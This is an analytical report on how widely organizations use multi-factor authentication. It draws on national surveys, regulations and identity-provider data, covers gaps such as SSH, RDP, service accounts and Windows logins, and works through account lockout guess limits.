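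In July 2025 the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the government's cyber security agency, surveyed 250 companies and found that 46.4 per cent had implemented 2FA (*Minder dan de helft van de Belgische bedrijven gebruikt de meest elementaire*, 2025). The agency was concerned with 2FA on external connections, such as an employee logging in from home. This is more relevant to attacks from the internet than the British wording, "any". With only 250 companies, the margin of error would be about six points even for a perfectly random sample. Seventy per cent of the companies thought it at least somewhat likely that cybercriminals would target them soon, evidently including many without 2FA.

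The British 47 per cent and the Belgian 46 per cent come from different questions put to different mixes of firms, so their closeness doesn't show that MFA use is similar in the two countries. Comparing size bands within one survey is safer, because all the firms answered the same question.

### Rules that require MFA

Several rules now require MFA, but they cover different organizations and different logins.

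New York has one of the broadest MFA requirements. Its Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other licensed financial companies, and since March 2018 its cybersecurity regulation has required MFA for people connecting to a company's internal network from outside. An amendment adopted in November 2023 extended this in stages. Since 1 November 2025, anyone who accesses any of a covered company's information systems has needed MFA, even from inside the office. The company's chief information security officer can approve an equivalent control in writing but must review that decision every year. Some small companies need MFA only for remote access, outside applications that hold non-public information, and privileged accounts such as those of administrators.

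PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies by contract to organizations that store, process or transmit card data. It used to require MFA for remote access and for administrators of the systems that handle card data. Since 31 March 2025 it has required MFA for nearly all network access to those systems, with exceptions such as accounts that run automated tasks.

Only 44 per cent of Dutch hospitality firms used MFA in 2024, although most hotels and restaurants take cards. The card standard's broader MFA requirement was not yet mandatory, but it might not have changed the figure much. A café whose payment provider manages its terminal may have no card systems of its own for staff to log in to, so it can meet the standard without using MFA for email.

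Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for basic security. It is voluntary for most organizations, although some government contracts require it. Since January 2022 applicants have needed MFA for administrators of their cloud services, and since 2023 for ordinary users too. From April 2026, applicants automatically fail if they leave MFA off a cloud service that offers it.

Schools can also use the scheme as a guide without seeking the certificate. Panellists at a webinar held by SWGfL, a British online safety charity, named MFA among the scheme's key controls and advised schools to begin with their highest-risk areas. A school that follows this advice can answer yes to the survey once its first system has MFA, even if its other systems don't have it yet.

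An executive order of May 2021 gave US federal civilian agencies 180 days to adopt MFA. In January 2022, the White House budget office told them to move their staff to phishing-resistant MFA by the end of September 2024.

Customers and insurers can also require MFA. One further education college told DSIT's interviewers that it now requires its suppliers to use auditable login procedures, such as MFA.

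An organization can comply with MFA rules without using MFA on every system. Suppose a hypothetical retailer with 60 employees uses cloud email, a small card payment system and an old stock server that staff can reach only from inside the office. Cyber Essentials requires MFA on the email, and PCI DSS requires it on the card system. Neither requires it on the stock server, so the retailer could comply with both even if an intruder on the office network needed only a password to log in to that server. The New York rule would cover the server, but it applies only to financial companies.

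### Whether the rules have raised adoption

New Cyber Essentials certificates can explain only part of the latest rise in 2FA among British businesses. DSIT reports that the share of businesses with 2FA rose from 40 to 47 per cent in a year, while the share holding the certificate rose from 3 to 5 per cent. Even if every additional certificate holder had previously lacked 2FA, they would account for about two of the seven points, or nearly three allowing for rounding. The certificate may also influence firms that read its requirements but never apply, though only 17 per cent of businesses had heard of it.

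Most of the growth in 2FA was among micro businesses, whereas certification rose most among large businesses, from 21 to 35 per cent, and small ones, from 5 to 12 per cent. Large firms had little room to improve because nearly all of them already had some 2FA. They may have extended it to more staff to pass certification, but a question about "any" 2FA can't measure that. The sample of small firms is too small to reliably detect a change of less than about six points.

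DSIT also estimates that 24 per cent of businesses have controls in all five technical areas of Cyber Essentials, though this is not an estimate of how many would pass. For user access control, the survey checks whether a firm restricts administrator rights, not whether it uses 2FA, so the 24 per cent can include firms with no 2FA.

The broader MFA requirements in the New York and card industry rules took effect in 2025, after the Dutch sector figures for 2024. Neither the British nor the Dutch survey separates out the firms subject to these rules, which also makes a before-and-after comparison difficult. MFA use among Dutch financial companies had already risen from 45 to 83 per cent by 2024, but it rose almost as much in health and social care, from 47 to 80 per cent, so the rise in finance alone is weak evidence for the effect of financial regulation.

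These surveys also can't show how many attacks MFA has prevented. In the Netherlands, the share of firms with at least one incident caused by an outside attack fell from 11 per cent in 2016 to 4 per cent in 2024, while MFA became much more common. Among the largest firms, nearly all of which had MFA in 2024, Statistics Netherlands puts the share at 16 per cent that year, down from 39 per cent in 2016. Comparing large firms with small ones would make MFA look harmful, because large firms have more systems to attack and more staff to notice an intrusion. The large decline among firms of the same size may partly reflect other precautions they adopted during the same years.

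## MFA by user in identity-provider data

Surveys can show whether an employer uses MFA anywhere, and companies that run login services can also count the people who use it. In Okta's latest study, 70 per cent of its customers' users used MFA. The last rate Microsoft appears to have published for its business customers is 41 per cent. Okta also found lower MFA use in larger organizations, whereas the British and Dutch surveys found the opposite.

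### From a login record to a percentage

An identity provider writes a record whenever someone tries to log in. The record typically includes the account, the application, the time, the network address, the proofs of identity supplied and the outcome. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, can also record why it required MFA. Microsoft says that when one of its own mandatory rules requires MFA, the log shows which application enforced the rule. Administrators can also pull summaries by login method. Office 365 IT Pros' *Reporting Authentication Method Usage Data via the Graph* offers a script that uses these summaries to list connections made without MFA and the applications involved.

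Okta counts a month of these records by user, and one login with a method is enough to count. One person can therefore count under several methods, as in this invented office of four:

| User | Logins during the month | MFA | Phishing-resistant | Password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Password and texted code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | Passkey | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Passkey on her laptop, password and texted code elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
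| Dev | Password alone | No | No | Yes |
| Adoption rate | | 75% | 50% | 75% |

Chloe counts as a user of phishing-resistant MFA, but the company also accepts her password and a texted code, which a fake login page could capture. Even Ben may have a password that works, though he never types it.

Optional MFA causes a similar problem, because a thief with a password might be able to skip it. In a survey reported in *'The gap was not the awareness'* (Sataua, 2026), nearly one in four security professionals said their MFA was optional.

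### Okta's rates by sector and country

Liu's figure of 70 per cent is for January 2025 and covers the employees, contractors and partners of Okta's commercial customers. It excludes logins by shoppers and other members of the public, which the Dutch survey may include.

MFA adoption among users was between 60 and 80 per cent in most sectors. It was 87 per cent in technology companies, 52 per cent in retail, and 42 per cent in transport and warehousing. Retail had gained nine percentage points in a year, more than any other sector, and Liu expected adoption there to keep rising because the criminal group Scattered Spider had attacked retailers in early 2025. Healthcare and pharmaceuticals rose from 70 to 74 per cent.

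Help Net Security's *Passwordless is finally happening, and users barely notice* reports that gaps remain in sectors with dispersed workforces. This may be because shop and warehouse staff often share a terminal and have no work phone to receive a code, while nearly everyone at a software company has their own laptop.

Rates also differ a lot between countries. CRN Asia's *India nears MFA saturation as enterprises shift focus to passwordless security* gives Okta's figure for India as 89.4 per cent, while Liu gives 62 per cent for Japan. In a single year, the rate rose from 62 to 81 per cent in Hong Kong and from 63 to 80 per cent in South Korea. Liu thinks regulation and growing awareness of security probably drove the increase across the Asia-Pacific region. But because Okta counts users, a few very large customers could also raise a small country's figure by many points if they turned on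 MFA.

These percentages are shares of people, but they can be mistaken for shares of companies. McDermid, Okta's chief security officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, writes in *Authentication in 2026* that 69 per cent of organizations in that region have implemented MFA. The number is presumably the share of Okta's users there who have MFA. If 69 per cent of users have it, nearly every company could have it for at least some of its users.

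Okta doesn't seem to have published a newer edition, so the data is almost two years old. Between January 2024 and January 2025, the rate rose two points each in the Americas and in the combined region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and seven points in Asia-Pacific. If growth has continued at a similar pace, the overall rate is probably in the mid-70s by now.

### How much of it resists phishing

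Far fewer people use MFA that a fake login page can't relay. Okta's *New report reveals trends in secure sign-in* (2023) reported that less than 4 per cent of users did. Liu reports 8.6 per cent for January 2024 and 14.0 per cent a year later. Okta has since changed which customers it counts, so the first figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones, but the growth is too large for that change to explain much of it.

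If the 70 per cent who used MFA include everyone in the 14 per cent, then 56 per cent of all users used only MFA that an attacker could relay. Another 30 per cent used no MFA. A relaying attack could therefore work on at least 86 per cent of users, and on more if people like Chloe can fall back on a weaker method.

Most of the growth came from FastPass, a feature of Okta's own login app that uses a cryptographic key in place of a password. Its share of users rose from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent. Okta's other phishing-resistant methods are smart cards and WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and security keys. The share of users who had one of these but not FastPass fell from 1.9 to 0.7 per cent, calculated by subtracting the FastPass share from the combined share. Some new FastPass users had probably been using another phishing-resistant method already.

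In January 2025, 93.0 per cent of users logged in with a password at least once, only slightly down from 95.1 per cent. The other 7 per cent didn't, so at least half of the 14 per cent with a phishing-resistant method also used a password that month. Using both isn't always a weakness, since some companies ask for a password and a security key together. Codes sent by text message (SMS), which Okta rates as low-assurance, fell from 17.5 to 15.3 per cent of users.

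*The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of security professionals in which 87 per cent knew about passkeys but 43 per cent still logged in to work with passwords, so lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using them. Okta ran the survey with Yubico, which sells security keys, and both companies gain from showing that there is room to improve. *Financial institutions stumbling into phishing-resistant MFA gaps, report warns* (Jadhav, 2026) describes implementation at banks and other financial firms as a patchwork. *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (Forrester, 2026) offers an explanation, which is that for years organizations treated phishing-resistant MFA as a goal only for administrators and other high-risk users.

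### Microsoft's customers

ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* reports that 41 per cent of "enterprise customers" use MFA, a figure from Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2024. "Enterprise customers" could mean organizations or the people who work for them. It seems more likely to mean the people, because nine in ten large British firms have at least some MFA and it would be odd if fewer than half of Microsoft's enterprise customers did.

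No newer customer rate seems to be available. Microsoft (2026) recommends phishing-resistant MFA in the takeaways and key figures published with its Digital Defense Report 2026, but doesn't say there how many customers use it.

The gap between 41 and 70 per cent is probably due largely to differences between the two companies' customers. Many organizations have Entra ID because it comes with the Microsoft business subscriptions they bought for email and Word, whereas Okta's customers chose to buy a login service. Microsoft's customers are therefore likely to be more typical of organizations in general, but a figure from 2024 is a poor guide to the end of 2026, especially as Microsoft has since made MFA compulsory for some logins.

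Microsoft also publishes a much higher figure for the company itself. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant MFA protects 99.97 per cent of "user/device pairs" at Microsoft. A pair is one person on one device, so an engineer with a laptop and a phone would count twice. A software company that sells login technology can evidently get very close to full coverage, but it has a stronger incentive to do so than, for example, a haulage firm.

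### Why larger organizations score lower at Okta

In the UK survey, large businesses are about twice as likely as micro businesses to have any MFA. At Okta's customers, however, the share of users with MFA falls as organizations get larger. Liu reports rates above 77 per cent for customers with fewer than 1,250 employees, 77 per cent for those with 1,250 to 3,999, and 71 per cent for those with 4,000 to 19,999. The overall rate is 70 per cent, so the rate for customers with 20,000 or more employees must be below that.

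The survey measures whether a firm has MFA anywhere, while Okta's data measure the share of people it reaches. This difference alone could produce opposite patterns. Suppose a small firm has one computer system and a 60 per cent chance of requiring MFA on it, while a large firm has five systems, each with an independent 45 per cent chance. In a survey, 60 per cent of small firms and 95 per cent of large ones (1 − 0.55⁵) would truthfully report having MFA somewhere. But if each firm's staff are spread evenly over its systems, MFA would cover 60 per cent of people at small firms and only 45 per cent at large ones.

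These chances are invented, but large organizations often did introduce MFA piecemeal. Okta said in its 2024 report that many organizations used to require it only for their most valuable systems. A firm with 15 office workers can extend it to everyone in an afternoon, but doing so is a big project when the workforce is large and varied. Fernando and Fernando (2026), in *Entra 🆔 News #165 → This week in Microsoft Entra*, recommend the example of General Motors, which has been moving nearly 200,000 people to passkeys.

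Presence and reach can't explain the whole conflict, though, because MFA can't cover more people than work for employers that have it. When the British results are weighted by jobs, about 56 per cent of people at firms with fewer than 250 employees work somewhere that has any MFA. If Okta's smaller customers were ordinary British firms of that size, their rate could be no higher than that, even if every firm with MFA applied it to everyone, but Okta finds more than 77 per cent. Small Dutch firms are more likely to have MFA than British ones, so their maximum would be higher, but those with MFA would still need to apply it to almost everyone to match Okta's figure.

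Self-selection is the obvious explanation for that gap. A firm with 20 employees that pays for a separate login service is unusual, and probably cares more about security than other firms its size. A company with 20,000 employees needs such a service just to manage its accounts, so buying one is a much weaker sign of caution. Okta's small customers are therefore less typical of small firms than its large customers are of large firms.

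Self-selection alone would not give large Okta customers lower MFA rates than small ones. If every customer applied MFA to all its staff, every size group would be at 100 per cent, however unusual the small customers were, so the lower rates also require incomplete coverage in large organizations.

Large organizations might also do more of their MFA outside Okta, where Okta doesn't record it. They are more likely to have several identity providers, perhaps after buying other companies. For this to explain the six-point gap between Okta's two published size groups, about one in five of the apparently unprotected users in the larger group (6 of 29 points) would have to complete MFA elsewhere, beyond any who do so in the smaller group. Those users would also have to go the whole month without an MFA login through Okta, since one is enough to be counted.

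That is possible, but the 2025 edition provides some evidence that it isn't the main explanation. Smaller customers still have higher MFA rates in that edition, even though it leaves out regulated environments, and so probably many of the government employees who log in with smart cards through another provider.

Microsoft's data may similarly miss people who use another company's MFA product, if it counts only Microsoft's own prompts. For example, a company can use Okta for MFA and Microsoft for email. Entra ID then accepts that a user completed MFA only if Okta sends a specific statement, called a claim. Microsoft's External MFA feature, now generally available, also connects other companies' MFA products directly to Entra ID.

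The mix of sectors might also contribute. Retail and transport have low rates and include some very large employers, while a small Okta customer may well be a software start-up. Liu gives rates by size and by sector separately, so readers can't compare large and small retailers.

Incomplete coverage in large organizations and self-selection among small ones are enough to explain the difference between Okta's figures and the surveys'. MFA outside Okta may also add a few percentage points. For a cyber range that imitates a large company, it is realistic to assume that the company has MFA but many accounts don't use it. At 70 per cent coverage, 6,000 of 20,000 employees would go a whole month without using it.

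### Rules for administrators

Identity providers can raise these numbers themselves by refusing logins without MFA. They have mostly started with administrators, who are few and whose accounts would let an attacker do the most damage.

Okta reported that 90 per cent of its customers' administrators used MFA in 2023. In 2024 it made MFA mandatory for the console they use to manage its service, and Liu reports 100 per cent adoption by August 2025. The rule guarantees that figure, because administrators can't open the console without MFA. The real change is larger than ten points suggests, because the console requires MFA at every visit, not just once a month. If one user in a hundred is an administrator, raising administrators' MFA use from 90 to 100 per cent adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate.

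In October 2024, Microsoft also began to require MFA for the websites where customers manage user accounts, devices and Azure, its cloud computing service. It began extending the requirement to the Microsoft 365 admin centre in February 2025. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* (2025) announced that the requirement for the Azure portal had reached all Azure tenants in March 2025, although customers with complex systems could ask to postpone it until the end of September.

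A second phase began on 1 October 2025 and covers command-line tools and the interfaces that programs use to manage Azure. Customers could postpone it until July 2026. This phase requires MFA to create, change or delete resources, but not to read them. An intruder with only an administrator's password could therefore still do useful reconnaissance from the command line, such as listing the company's cloud servers, unless the company has a stricter rule of its own.

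The mandate covers emergency accounts and overrides any exemptions a company has made for particular people. It doesn't cover other applications, such as email, or the special identities that Microsoft provides for automated software. A company with 1,000 employees and ten administrators could comply by using MFA on 1 per cent of its accounts.

Mandates like this can push the share of organizations that report having any MFA towards 100 per cent while hardly changing the share of users who have it. They may have contributed to the latest rise among British micro businesses. The owner of a five-person firm is often its Microsoft 365 administrator, and would have started having to use MFA in the admin centre during 2025, before or during that year's interviews. DSIT didn't ask why firms had adopted MFA, so this is only a guess that fits the dates.

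For ordinary employees, Microsoft has relied more on defaults that customers can change. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft introduces new authentication recommendation engine for Entra*, business customers adopted MFA so slowly that Microsoft turned it on by default for all new organizations. In pursuit of its stated goal of 100 per cent MFA adoption, it later introduced recommended policies that customers had 90 days to review, customize or disable.

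### Passkeys by default

Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would make passkeys the default in Entra ID and stop sending login codes by text message and phone call. Attackers can phish both kinds of code or intercept them by SIM swapping, which means persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Microsoft also said that AI-assisted phishing campaigns had click-through rates as high as 54 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for traditional ones. The first number is a maximum and the second is closer to an average, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

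Microsoft's *MC1426371* (2026), a notice to administrators that the company updated in September, gives this timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Gradual rollout begins. Users get a prompt to register a passkey, which they can skip |
| 30 October 2026 | Customers can choose a telecom provider to carry codes in Microsoft's place |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft stops sending codes to most users |
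| 1 July 2027 | Microsoft stops sending codes to Global Administrators and external users |

As of December 2026, Microsoft is still mostly encouraging the change rather than requiring it. Customers can opt out temporarily until February, and after that they can keep using text messages and calls if they contract with a telecom provider. Global Administrators, who have the most power over a company's accounts, can keep using Microsoft's codes five months longer than most of their colleagues.

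The prompt appears when someone logs in with MFA, so an employee whose company never asks for MFA may never see it. In the short term, the campaign should mainly move people from one kind of MFA to another. It could therefore raise the phishing-resistant share a lot without changing the overall MFA rate much. If Entra users resemble Okta's, 15 per cent of whom used text messages in a month, a sizeable minority will have to switch or rely on an outside telecom provider.

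In a separate change, Microsoft is now letting people who have only a password register a passkey without first setting up another form of MFA, such as text messages. Microsoft says that requiring this extra step pushed users towards weaker methods.

Passkey use can also rise at companies that don't require MFA. Microsoft's *MC1411574* explains that, even at these companies, Entra ID may prompt someone who has both a password and a passkey to log in with the passkey. An employee who accepts would count as a phishing-resistant user in a monthly rate like Okta's. But anyone at that prompt can cancel and choose another available method, so an attacker who has the employee's password could use that instead.

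## Logins without MFA inside organizations that use it

An identity provider can require a second factor only for logins that pass through it. Most companies also have systems that check passwords without it, so an administrator can turn on MFA for every employee and still leave some logins that need only a password.

### Where the second factor goes missing

Remote-access gateways can accept logins without MFA even when the organization requires it elsewhere. A virtual private network (VPN) gateway connects staff at home to the internal network, and many companies bought theirs years before they had a cloud identity provider. Unless someone links the two, the gateway may check passwords directly against the company's directory, and the provider's MFA rule won't apply. Some companies also have gateways that the security team has forgotten or never knew about, such as equipment inherited in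 a merger or a connection that a supplier installed to service a machine. Forescout, which sells remote-access software, wrote in April 2026 that undocumented contractor connections are common at industrial sites. It noted that the December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid reportedly relied on valid VPN credentials reused across sites.

Older email programs typically send the username and password every time they connect, using protocols that have no step for entering an MFA code. Newer programs can send a token that the user obtained through an MFA login, but a company may keep the old method switched on for a scanner or accounting package that can't use tokens. Microsoft shut off password-only access for most older mail protocols in its cloud email service by early 2023, with an exception for sending mail. Some services offer "app passwords", long random passwords for programs that can't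 handle MFA. They are hard to guess, but a thief who copies one doesn't need a second factor.

Many applications and devices keep their own lists of usernames and passwords. When a company connects an old stock system to single sign-on, the original login page often keeps working, sometimes deliberately, so that administrators can log in if the identity provider fails. *runZero Research Report* (Moore, King and Sellers, 2024) found password logins more common on storage and networking devices, where accounts are less likely to belong to one person. MFA is awkward to use on shared accounts because several people would need the same phone or key. Local accounts also stay active after their owners leave, since disabling someone's account at the identity provider doesn't affect a separate password on a network switch.

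Companies also exempt people on purpose, for example by waiving MFA for staff without a work phone or skipping the prompt for anyone in the office. Osterman Research's *The State of the Identity Attack Surface* (2023) suggests that partial coverage is normal in larger organizations. It is based on a May and June 2023 survey of 637 people with identity-management jobs at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. About 35 per cent said MFA protected almost everyone in the workforce, while 64 per cent said it protected only specific users, such as administrators. The only other answer was "none", so a company with MFA on 70 per cent of its staff had no accurate option. Silverfort, which paid for the survey, sells MFA for systems that it says other products can't protect, so it benefits from results that show gaps.

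### Accounts that software uses

A backup program may log in to every file server each night, when nobody is there to approve the login on a phone. Companies therefore normally don't require MFA for the service accounts these programs use, even though many of those accounts have more access than an ordinary employee.

*The Identity Underground Report*, published by Silverfort, puts service accounts at 31 per cent of all users. BetaNews' *Non-human identities pose security risks for enterprises* (2024) gives an average of 30 per cent, and says the share may be as high as half in smaller organizations. BetaNews attributes the 30 per cent figure to a survey of more than 600 people, but Silverfort's *Insecurity in the shadows* says the company used data from hundreds of customers as well as the Osterman survey. The figure more likely comes from the customer data, because only 5.7 per cent of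 Osterman's respondents had full visibility of their own service accounts. Silverfort's customers chose a product that finds and protects these accounts, so they may have more of them than other companies do.

Including service accounts, which are used by software, can lower measured MFA coverage a lot. Suppose a company has 690 accounts for people and 310 for software, and MFA covers 70 per cent of the first group and none of the second. It then protects 483 of the 1,000 accounts, or 48 per cent.

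The lower figure is less worrying if the company protects its service accounts in other ways, such as giving them long random passwords, changing those passwords automatically and allowing each account to log in only from the machines that need it. But a company can't do this for accounts it doesn't know about, and only 22 per cent of Osterman's respondents were highly confident that they could prevent attackers from misusing service accounts.

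### SSH servers that accept passwords

Scans from outside an organization usually reveal little about its use of MFA, but SSH (Secure Shell) is a partial exception. SSH is an encrypted protocol for controlling a computer remotely, and the usual way to manage Linux servers. Before anyone logs in, an SSH server normally lists the login methods it accepts, so a scanner can learn whether passwords are among them.

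The main alternative is a cryptographic key. The server stores the public half, and the user's computer proves that it holds the private half. Keys are practically impossible to guess, but a key alone isn't MFA. Someone who copies the private key can use it unless a passphrase protects it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of the Password Authentication Vulnerability in SSH* describes an internet-wide scan from November 2018. The researchers found 24.5 million addresses that responded on the standard SSH port and tried to log in once to each of a sample of about 44,000, using an empty password and a username that identified the attempt as research. Each reply showed whether the server disallowed passwords altogether or had only rejected that one. About 30,000 servers responded, and more than 65 per cent allowed password logins. If the same share held for the 20 million SSH servers that the researchers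 estimated were online, about 13 million accepted passwords.

The researchers call 65 per cent a lower bound because many servers had disappeared by the time of the login attempt. Those missing servers could make a count too low, but the percentage could be off in either direction, because they might have been more or less likely than the rest to accept passwords. A few servers may also have required a key after the password, which this test wouldn't reveal.

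A more recent scan, reported in *Charting The SSH Multiverse* (Moore, 2025), found about 22 million addresses with the SSH port open, but only 15.4 million reached the login stage. Many of the others were faulty or were tarpits, which deliberately waste a scanner's time. Moore doesn't give the share that accepted passwords, but if it was still 65 per cent, about 10 million servers did.

These numbers don't measure the share of companies, because the scans also count home routers and hobbyists' rented servers. Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2025) say in *Catch-22* that passwords remain especially common on embedded devices, such as cameras and routers, and on systems run by less experienced people.

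Munteanu and colleagues also looked for servers that attackers had already taken over. Intruders often install their own public key so that they can return, which means that changing a guessed password may not keep them out. An SSH server's replies usually reveal whether a given key is installed. Using 52 keys that a security company had linked to attackers, the researchers found more than 21,700 compromised servers in 144 countries. They didn't establish how the intruders first got into each server, so the count doesn't measure the harm from password logins.

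Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners, treats an exposed SSH server as merely worth knowing about. According to *INFO*, its guide to these warnings, Shadowserver raises the severity to medium if the server accepts passwords, because attackers try to guess them every day.

### Exposed remote desktops

Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) lets someone see and control a Windows computer over a network. In April 2026, Forescout used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to count more than 1.8 million RDP servers on the public internet. The body of Forescout's post and WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *Forescout Reports Risk to ICS/OT Environments by Exposed Remote Access Services* (2026), both give this figure. The post's opening summary gives 8 million, which is evidently a misprint.

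Rapid7 (2020), another security company, counted about 4 million RDP servers with its own scanner. The number has probably fallen since then, though some of the difference may come from how the two companies scan.

Forescout counted the remote desktops that attackers can reach, but its scan can't detect which of them lack MFA. Still, companies that protect remote desktops with MFA often put them behind a VPN or another gateway, so the directly exposed ones may well be less protected than average.

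Most of these addresses belong to internet providers and hosting companies, and some are decoys that researchers run to attract attackers. Forescout could assign only 91,000 of the RDP servers, about 5 per cent, to an industry. Retail, services and education had the most. This method probably misses many small firms, which, as Rapid7 noted, often run remote desktops over an ordinary business internet connection.

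Forescout also found 1.6 million servers using VNC, another system for controlling a screen remotely. Almost 60,000 of them, about 4 per cent, had no authentication at all, not even a password, and more than 670 of those gave direct access to industrial control panels.

### SSH on company networks

Scans from inside companies cover machines that an outside scan can't reach. Moore, King and Sellers work for runZero, whose software lists the devices on its customers' networks, and they analysed a sample of almost four million devices. They found these login methods on the devices that ran SSH:

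| Methods the SSH server offers | Share |
|---|---|
| Password, alone or with other methods | 82% |
| Interactive prompt, but not the standard password method | 10% |
| Key only | 8% |

runZero summarizes this as 92 per cent of systems allowing password-based logins, which combines the first two rows. The interactive prompt can ask for a one-time code, so some systems in the second row may use MFA. Many others use the prompt simply to ask for a password, and a scan of the available methods doesn't separate the two.

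The 82 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with the 65 per cent from the 2018 internet scan, because both refer to the standard password method. The difference is weak evidence that companies are less strict about logins on their own networks than on the internet, as one would expect if administrators trust the network boundary to keep strangers out. The evidence is weak because the scans were more than five years apart and covered different mixes of equipment, and runZero's sample includes some devices reachable from the internet.

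### Login inside a Windows network

On most Windows networks, an employee logs in once and can then open files and use servers without further prompts. Active Directory makes this possible mainly through a protocol called Kerberos:

1. The employee logs in to a computer with a password. The computer proves to a domain controller, a server that runs Active Directory, that it has the right one.
2. The domain controller issues a ticket, a piece of encrypted data that the computer keeps, usually for up to ten hours.
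3. When the employee opens a shared folder, the computer presents this ticket to the domain controller and gets a second ticket for that particular file server.
4. The file server checks the second ticket and opens the folder if the employee has permission to use it.

The employee takes part only in the first step, and the computer handles the rest in the background. This spares employees from entering a code every time they open a folder, but malicious software running under an employee's login can generally use the same access without a prompt.

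Some systems still use NTLM, an older protocol in which the server sends a random number and the computer replies with a value calculated from the password hash. This exchange doesn't include a second factor either. *The Identity Underground Report* found that 37 per cent of administrators logged in with NTLM, which it warned could let attackers obtain their passwords. NTLM doesn't transmit the password, so an attacker would have to work it out from the captured reply. Moving these administrators to Kerberos would reduce that risk but wouldn't by itself add MFA.

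Companies can strengthen the first step of Kerberos by requiring a smart card or Windows Hello, which uses a PIN, fingerprint or face to unlock a key stored on the computer. A stolen password is then less useful for logging in at a desk, but the tickets issued afterwards still work without another check.

They can also install software that requires a second factor when someone opens a remote desktop on a server. The same server may accept commands from an administration tool, or requests for its files, without one. Osterman Research argues that MFA on one route is useless if another route to the same system lacks it. This is too strong if a firewall blocks the other route, but many administration tools need that route open.

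An organization can protect several routes at once by requiring MFA on a jump host and configuring its other servers to refuse administrative connections from anywhere else. It can also use privileged access management, which keeps administrators' passwords in a vault and can require MFA before releasing one. In Osterman's survey, only 10 per cent of organizations had fully deployed such a system, and 14 per cent hadn't started. Silverfort sells a product that works with the directory and can require a second factor before a request goes through, so the company has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of Windows logins.

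These shortcomings affect most large organizations. In the survey, 92 per cent of organizations still ran a directory on their own premises, usually alongside a cloud identity provider.

### How much of the inside MFA covers

Osterman Research asked organizations about eleven types of systems and access methods, including remote desktops, SSH, shared drives, command-line administration and old applications. Of these organizations, 66.5 per cent fully protected fewer than half of the types that applied to them.

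For each kind of system, the possible answers were none, partial and all, so a company with MFA on 90 of its 100 remote desktops would not count as fully protecting them. The share of systems with MFA could therefore be much higher than the result suggests. But the list includes VPNs, which are entrances to the network and among the most likely places to have MFA, so internal coverage would probably look worse without them.

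Silverfort's *The Voice of the Identity Practitioners is Clear* exaggerates the report's findings by stating that only 6.7 per cent of organizations have MFA on all their critical resources. The report's figure of 7 per cent is for its highest maturity level, which requires strong protection for only 60 per cent of the eleven kinds of resource. That level also requires MFA for almost everyone in the workforce, so an organization could protect all its resources and still miss it because MFA covers too few of its staff.

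The survey is more than three years old, and no newer one seems to measure internal coverage in the same way. About 35 per cent of organizations covered almost all of their staff with MFA, but only one in eight covered more than 70 per cent of the listed kinds of system. Even if every organization in the second group was also in the first, about 22 per cent of organizations had MFA for almost all of their staff but lacked it on at least 30 per cent of the kinds of system they used.

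An intruder with a stolen password is therefore more likely to face MFA when logging in from the internet than when moving between file shares and servers inside the network. Leaving out MFA is usually less unrealistic in a cyber range that starts after the intruder has got in than in one that starts outside. The exception is a range meant to represent a company that requires MFA at its jump host and blocks routes that bypass it.

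## Account lockout and rate limits

When a login needs only a password, an attacker's chances depend heavily on how many guesses the system allows. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker could try the 100,000 most common passwords on one account in about 17 minutes. Microsoft's recommended lockout settings for Windows allow at most 864 guesses a day without locking the account, and at that rate the same list would take almost four months.

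Limits like this make the most difference for passwords of medium strength, because an attacker would guess "Password1" in the first few tries whatever the limit, and would never guess a random string of twelve letters and digits even without one.

The British and Dutch surveys don't cover lockout or rate limits, so the next best evidence is the default settings of common software and tests of how many guesses websites accept.

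### How Windows counts failed logins

Three settings control lockout in a Windows domain, the group of accounts and computers that Active Directory manages. The threshold is the number of failed logins that locks an account. The window is how long the account must go without a failed login before the count returns to zero. The duration is how long the lock lasts. According to Microsoft's *Details of Account Lockout Settings and Processes*, a guide from the Windows Server 2003 era, a duration of zero keeps the account locked until an administrator unlocks it.

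Active Directory stores each account's failure count and the time of its latest failure. Microsoft's *3.1.5.14.6 Account Lockout State Maintenance* gives the exact procedure for password-change requests, and ordinary logins appear to follow the same rule:

1. If the latest failure is older than the window, the server sets the count to one. Otherwise it adds one.
2. The server records the current time as the time of the latest failure.
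3. If the count has reached the threshold, the server locks the account.

A correct password resets the count of failed logins to zero. ITPro Today's *Understanding Windows' Account Lockout Security Feature* explains that Windows Server 2003 also compares a wrong password with the account's last two passwords and doesn't count a match as a failure. This helps an employee whose phone keeps sending last month's password.

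Large networks have several domain controllers, and each keeps its own count of failed logins. One of them also keeps each account's total across all controllers, so an attacker can't get more guesses by switching to another.

### 864 guesses a day

Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* suggests ten failures as a starting point, and Microsoft's *Reset account lockout counter after* gives a recommended window of 15 minutes. The tenth failure locks the account, so an attacker can make nine guesses in quick succession, wait slightly more than 15 minutes and make nine more. A day has room for 96 of these bursts:

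9 × (1,440 minutes ÷ 15) = 9 × 96 = 864

No other timing allows more guesses without a lockout, because failures 15 minutes apart or less all add to the same count, which can't go above nine. Guessing once every 100 seconds also averages nine guesses per 15 minutes, but the gaps are too short for the count to restart, so the tenth guess locks the account.

The older guide is inconsistent about whether an account locks when failures reach the threshold or only when they exceed it. Locking only above the threshold would allow ten guesses per burst and 960 a day, but the procedure above supports locking at the threshold.

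With a threshold of T failures and a window of W minutes, the daily maximum is (T − 1) × 1,440 ÷ W:

| Threshold | Window | Most guesses per account per day without a lock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 minutes | 384 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 432 |
| 10 | 15 minutes | 864 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 1,296 |
| 0 (lockout off) | None | No limit |

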